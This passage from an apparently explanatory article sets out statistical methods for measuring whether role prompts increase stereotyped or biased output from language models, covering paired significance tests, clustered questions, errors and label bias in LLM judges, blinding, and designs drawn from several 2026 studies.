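The item and wording effects cancel because they are the same for both roles. Suppose the role-by-wording effects for the careers adviser have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With one wording, the difference between roles has a standard error of at least 4.2 points (3 × √2), however many questions the tester asks. Using four wordings halves this minimum to 2.1 points.

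Sampling more answers to each question also has limited benefit. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with one sample per question, two cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

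Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to remove the noise. A model that answers "true" 55% of the time on one question and 95% of the time on another will answer "true" to both at a temperature of zero. The answers become repeatable, but the difference between the questions is lost, and the test no longer measures how the model behaves at its usual temperature.

### Counting the verdicts that change

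For a simple significance test, suppose the tester takes one verdict per question in the matching role and one in the neutral role.

| | Biased in neutral role | Unbiased in neutral role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased in matching role | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| Unbiased in matching role | 40 | 680 | 720 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The rates are 28% and 24%, a difference of 4 percentage points. If a test treats them as results from two unrelated sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is 1.96 percentage points, so z = 4 / 1.96, or about 2.0. That is barely significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a z of at least 1.96.

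But both conditions used the same questions, and 880 of them got the same verdict twice. Those questions reveal nothing about which role is more biased. McNemar's test uses only the 120 that changed. If the role made no difference, about half of them should have changed in each direction. With b changes towards bias and c away from it,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (80 − 40) / √120 ≈ 3.7

A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 3,000 tests. The paired test uses the same data but removes the differences between easy and provocative questions. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it requires no new answers.

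Some of the 40 changes away from bias may be chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but the role may also have made the model fairer on some questions. Sampling several answers to each question in each role would help to distinguish these possibilities. The tester would then compare the share of biased answers to each question between the two roles, and calculate the standard error from the 1,000 differences.

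Researchers can check the whole procedure by running the neutral role twice and comparing the two sets of responses. If the analysis often finds a significant difference between them, its standard errors are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, on two samples from the same model.

### Questions that belong together

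McNemar's test assumes that each question gives independent evidence, but the 1,000 questions come in 50 groups of 20. If the model treats careers advisers as prejudiced, it may become more biased on many of the questions about them at once. Those 20 questions then provide less evidence than 20 questions about different professions.

Suppose the differences between the two roles have a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance, is

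1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The standard error grows by the square root of 2.9, or about 1.7, and z falls from 3.7 to about 2.1.

| Analysis | z | 95% interval for added bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent sets of questions | 2.0 | 0.2 to 7.8 |
| Paired questions | 3.7 | 1.9 to 6.1 |
| Paired questions in groups | 2.1 | 0.4 to 7.6 |

The correct analysis gives nearly the same result as the naive one only because two mistakes happened to cancel out. If the correlation within groups had been higher, the naive test would have exaggerated the evidence.

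Because the questions are grouped by profession, adding professions helps the tester more than adding questions for each profession. The 1,000 questions give about as much information as 345 independent ones (1,000 / 2.9). Tripling the number of questions for each profession would raise this to only about 435, because the design effect would grow to 6.9. Tripling the number of professions would raise it to about 1,030 with the same total of 3,000 questions.

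Miller found that accounting for grouping made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Paraphrases and repeated samples also form groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions, so all the paraphrases of a question stay together.

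The last interval in the table excludes zero, but it includes both a trivial increase and one of more than 7 points, so it doesn't show whether the increase is large enough to matter. If the interval had run from −1 to 6, the result would have been non-significant, but that would not have shown that the role was harmless. To show that, the tester has to decide in advance what increase is too small to matter, such as 2 points, and then collect enough data for the whole interval to lie below it.

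### When the judge reacts to the role

All of this assumes that the verdicts are correct. In most of the larger experiments, an LLM judges the answers, and its mistakes can look like a role effect. The judge in the table normally catches 90% of biased answers and wrongly flags 10% of unbiased ones.

| Judge | True rates, matching / neutral (%) | Reported rates (%) | Reported difference (points) |
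|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 28 / 24 | 28.0 / 24.0 | 4.0 |
| Makes the same mistakes in both roles | 28 / 24 | 32.4 / 29.2 | 3.2 |
| Flags 15% of unbiased answers in the matching role | 24 / 24 | 33.0 / 29.2 | 3.8 |
| Catches only 80% of biased answers in the matching role | 28 / 24 | 29.6 / 29.2 | 0.4 |

When a judge makes mistakes equally often in both conditions, the measured difference shrinks but keeps its direction. The third judge creates an effect where none exists, perhaps because it is more likely to label an answer biased when the prompt includes "You are a police officer". The fourth hides a real effect, perhaps because it doesn't count a biased remark as bias when the remark fits the role. Adding more questions would make these wrong results look more certain without correcting them.

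*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) derives the general rule for comparing two versions of a product. The rule uses the judge's sensitivity (Se), the share of positive cases it recognises, and its specificity (Sp), the share of negative cases it correctly rejects. If the judge has the same error rates on both versions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. If the error rates differ, they add a further term that can outweigh the true difference. In one example, a judge that is three percentage points less sensitive to one version turns a true improvement of 2 points into an apparent decline of 0.25 points.

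Judges react to labels. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of answers with invented details about their origin, then swapped the details and left the answers unchanged. Swapping labels that dated one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025 changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions, and how often Claude 3 Haiku did by 71 points on creative writing. Neither model's explanations ever mentioned the date. The judges also favoured answers attributed to experts and educated writers. All six models are now old, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a judge's explanation to find out whether a role prompt influenced it.

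### Blinding and human checks

The simplest protection is blinding, which means hiding the role prompt from the judge, mixing the answers from all conditions and removing any labels. Some answers still reveal the role, for example by beginning "As a careers adviser". The tester can delete such phrases, or check whether the result holds among answers that don't contain them. The tester can also ask the judge to guess the role, to see how well the blinding worked.

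A judge has to know the assigned role to score how well an answer fits it. The tester therefore needs separate judges for role fidelity and bias, or at least separate requests, so that knowing the role doesn't affect the bias score.

*Stable Personas* reports a blinded check in which three LLM judges and five psychologists rated texts without seeing the persona descriptions. The psychologists rated 20 of the texts. The two groups' average ratings agreed closely (intraclass correlation 0.95), but with so few texts the 95% interval was wide, from 0.57 to 0.99. The sample also mixed people with almost no symptoms and people with severe ones, who are easy to tell apart. Agreement among the LLM judges fell from 0.83 after six turns of conversation to 0.69 after eighteen, so a check on short texts may not hold for long ones.

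Human labels can also correct the judge's totals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening:

true rate = (reported rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the judge that makes equal mistakes, the formula turns the reported 32.4% into the correct rate of 28% ((0.324 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8). But the formula fails if the tester measures the judge's accuracy once and uses it for both roles. The judge that flags too many unbiased answers in the matching role produced a false difference of 3.8 points, which the shared correction would increase to almost 4.8.

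Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data on two models' answers to examination questions. Fiedler measured the judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.09 when it judged Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 when it judged Qwen 2.5's. Applying the same correction to both models on these questions could give a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model, and the same reasoning supports doing so for each role.

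Such checks need many human labels. If a judge flags 15% of unbiased answers in one role and 10% in the other, people would need to label about 350 unbiased answers from each role for the gap to reach two standard errors. Blinding takes almost no work by comparison, so it makes sense to blind first and then use the human labels to look for large remaining differences.

The choice of judge also affects the results. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared ten reasoning models as judges under several designs, and the choice of model caused more variation than anything else they changed. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges from four families of open models favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Some of this favouritism would cancel out when one model plays both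 of the roles being compared, but not all of it if a role made the model's style harder for a related judge to recognise. A judge from another family is therefore safer.

Using several judges is better still. Collecting more items can overcome the luck of which items were in the test, but not the judge's errors (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026). Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the sources of uncertainty in a safety test with 141 answers from four chatbots. The choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%, and the overall effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

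Messing then estimated that using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the original test. Adding two more prompts and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Wording mattered little in this test, but the judges were scoring fixed answers. Rewording a role prompt changes the answers themselves, so a role experiment still needs several wordings.

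### Two groups and two opposite attributes

Three papers from 2026 are useful for designing a role experiment, although none of them reports one. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured stereotypes in language models without any role prompt. It calculated how likely a sentence is under a model by averaging the log probabilities of its tokens. A common test compares "Boys are good at math" with "Girls are good at math" and treats the likelier sentence as the model's stereotype.

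Stepanova and colleagues show that this test can give contradictory results. In Llama 3.1 8B, "are good at math" scored higher after "Girls" (−2.82) than after "Boys" (−3.15), so the model seems to associate mathematical ability with girls. But "are bad at math" also scored higher after "Girls" (−2.78) than after "Boys" (−3.26), so the model seems to associate a lack of ability with girls too. Depending on the model and language, 17% to 30% of the stereotypes they tested produced contradictions like this. The model may simply assign a higher probability to sentences about girls, regardless of what they say.

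Their interaction measure subtracts one comparison from the other:

(boys − girls, good at math) − (boys − girls, bad at math) = −0.33 − (−0.48) = +0.15

The general preference for girls cancels out, and a slight association between boys and mathematical ability remains. A second measure, mutual information, is how well the group predicts the attribute, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). It ignores the direction of an association, so opposite stereotypes don't cancel out in an average. In this example, the published probabilities give about 0.001, a very weak association.

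The researchers also had two language models paraphrase each stereotype, and about ten versions of each passed automatic quality checks. They randomly split these versions in half and ranked the stereotypes by strength within each half. With strength measured by mutual information, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.62, so results from a single wording are weak evidence that one stereotype is stronger than another. They then divided the variance of the mutual information scores among several sources.

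| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Type of bias | 10.4 |
| Language and type of bias together | 6.2 |
| Language | 6.1 |
| Model | 4.4 |
| Other combinations | 8.3 |
| Remainder | 64.6 |

The remainder is large partly because of the design. The analysis used 3,528 scores, which matches one score for each of 98 stereotypes in four languages and nine models. Differences between individual stereotypes of the same type are therefore counted in the remainder, and the table has no separate term for wording.

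A tester could turn this into a role experiment by placing a role prompt before all four sentences and calculating the interaction for the matching role and for the neutral role. The difference between the two results is the role's effect on the stereotype. The tester would also keep a score for each paraphrase so the analysis could include the role-by-wording term. The method requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and it measures associations rather than what a chatbot would write.

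### Patterns across thousands of stories

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for stereotypes in what models write freely. Each prompt gave a story's main character one attribute, such as being a woman or having a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Twenty-three models wrote about 650,000 stories in ten languages. Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes, including those the prompt had left open. The models writing the stories had no assigned role.

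A single story about a female secretary is harmless, so the researchers looked for patterns across many stories. They measured each association by its lift:

lift = P(attribute b | prompt gave attribute a) / P(attribute b)

If 5% of all characters have office support jobs and 12% of the women do, the lift is 12% divided by 5%, or 2.4. The 79 attribute values can form more than 5,000 pairs, and at the 5% level over 250 of these could look significant by chance. The researchers therefore used Fisher's exact test with a correction for the number of comparisons, and kept only associations with a lift of at least 2.

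This left 1,580 associations. Many were unremarkable, such as old people being retired, so 247 people in the UK rated how much each one reinforced a harmful stereotype. About 15% counted as harmful. Every model produced between 20 and 45 of them, even models that score almost perfectly on older multiple-choice tests of bias. For example, all 23 models associated non-binary characters with the arts, and ten associated high incomes with being Jewish.

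To test the effect of a role, a tester could give the model the same story prompts both as a careers adviser and in the neutral role. The tester should compare each association's lift in the two roles directly. If each set were filtered separately, an association with a lift of 2.1 in one role and 1.9 in the other would appear in only one list, although it had barely changed. Each model also wrote only one story per prompt, so a role experiment would need repeats to measure sampling effects.

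Le Jeune and colleagues made one such comparison, between three sets of instructions, and tested the differences with McNemar's test. Forbidding stereotypical portrayals tended to reduce harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters produced about as many as neutral instructions did.

### Human-likeness and generalisation in the same reply

A role might make a chatbot both more human-like and more prone to stereotypes. Testing for each with different prompts would not show whether the two changes occur together. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, scored both in the same replies. Three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered about 376,000 questions from Reddit forums connected with seven countries. Judges checked the replies for nine human-like behaviours, including empathy and claims to a personal history, and for generalising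 language, meaning statements that attribute a trait to a whole group. They also recorded whether each reply took the viewpoint of an insider in the country concerned.

The judges didn't know which model had written a reply. The statistical analysis allowed for the fact that all three models answered the same questions. To find out whether two features go together, the researchers calculated

Δ = P(second feature | first present) − P(second feature | first absent)

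Generalising language was largely unrelated to human-like wording, but replies from an insider's viewpoint were more likely to express empathy, validation or emotion. Pawar and colleagues caution that this link may partly result from how the replies were judged. A phrase such as "I understand how frustrating that is" can count as evidence of both empathy and an insider's viewpoint, and the same small Llama model judged both.

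Two human annotators also checked 150 replies for each type of judgment. Both rejected 29% of the "generalising" labels but almost none of the "not generalising" ones, so the published rates of generalisation are probably too high. The annotators saw the judge's label and decided whether it was correct, which may have encouraged them to agree with it. Having them label the replies independently would be a stricter test.

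The researchers gave all three models the same instruction, to be a helpful assistant that answers directly, and deliberately assigned no cultural persona. A tester could adapt this design by having each model answer the same questions as a friend and in the neutral role, with blinded judges from different model families scoring both sets. If the friend's replies contained more empathy and more generalisations, the tester could use Δ to check whether the generalisations appeared mainly in the empathetic replies or in other replies.
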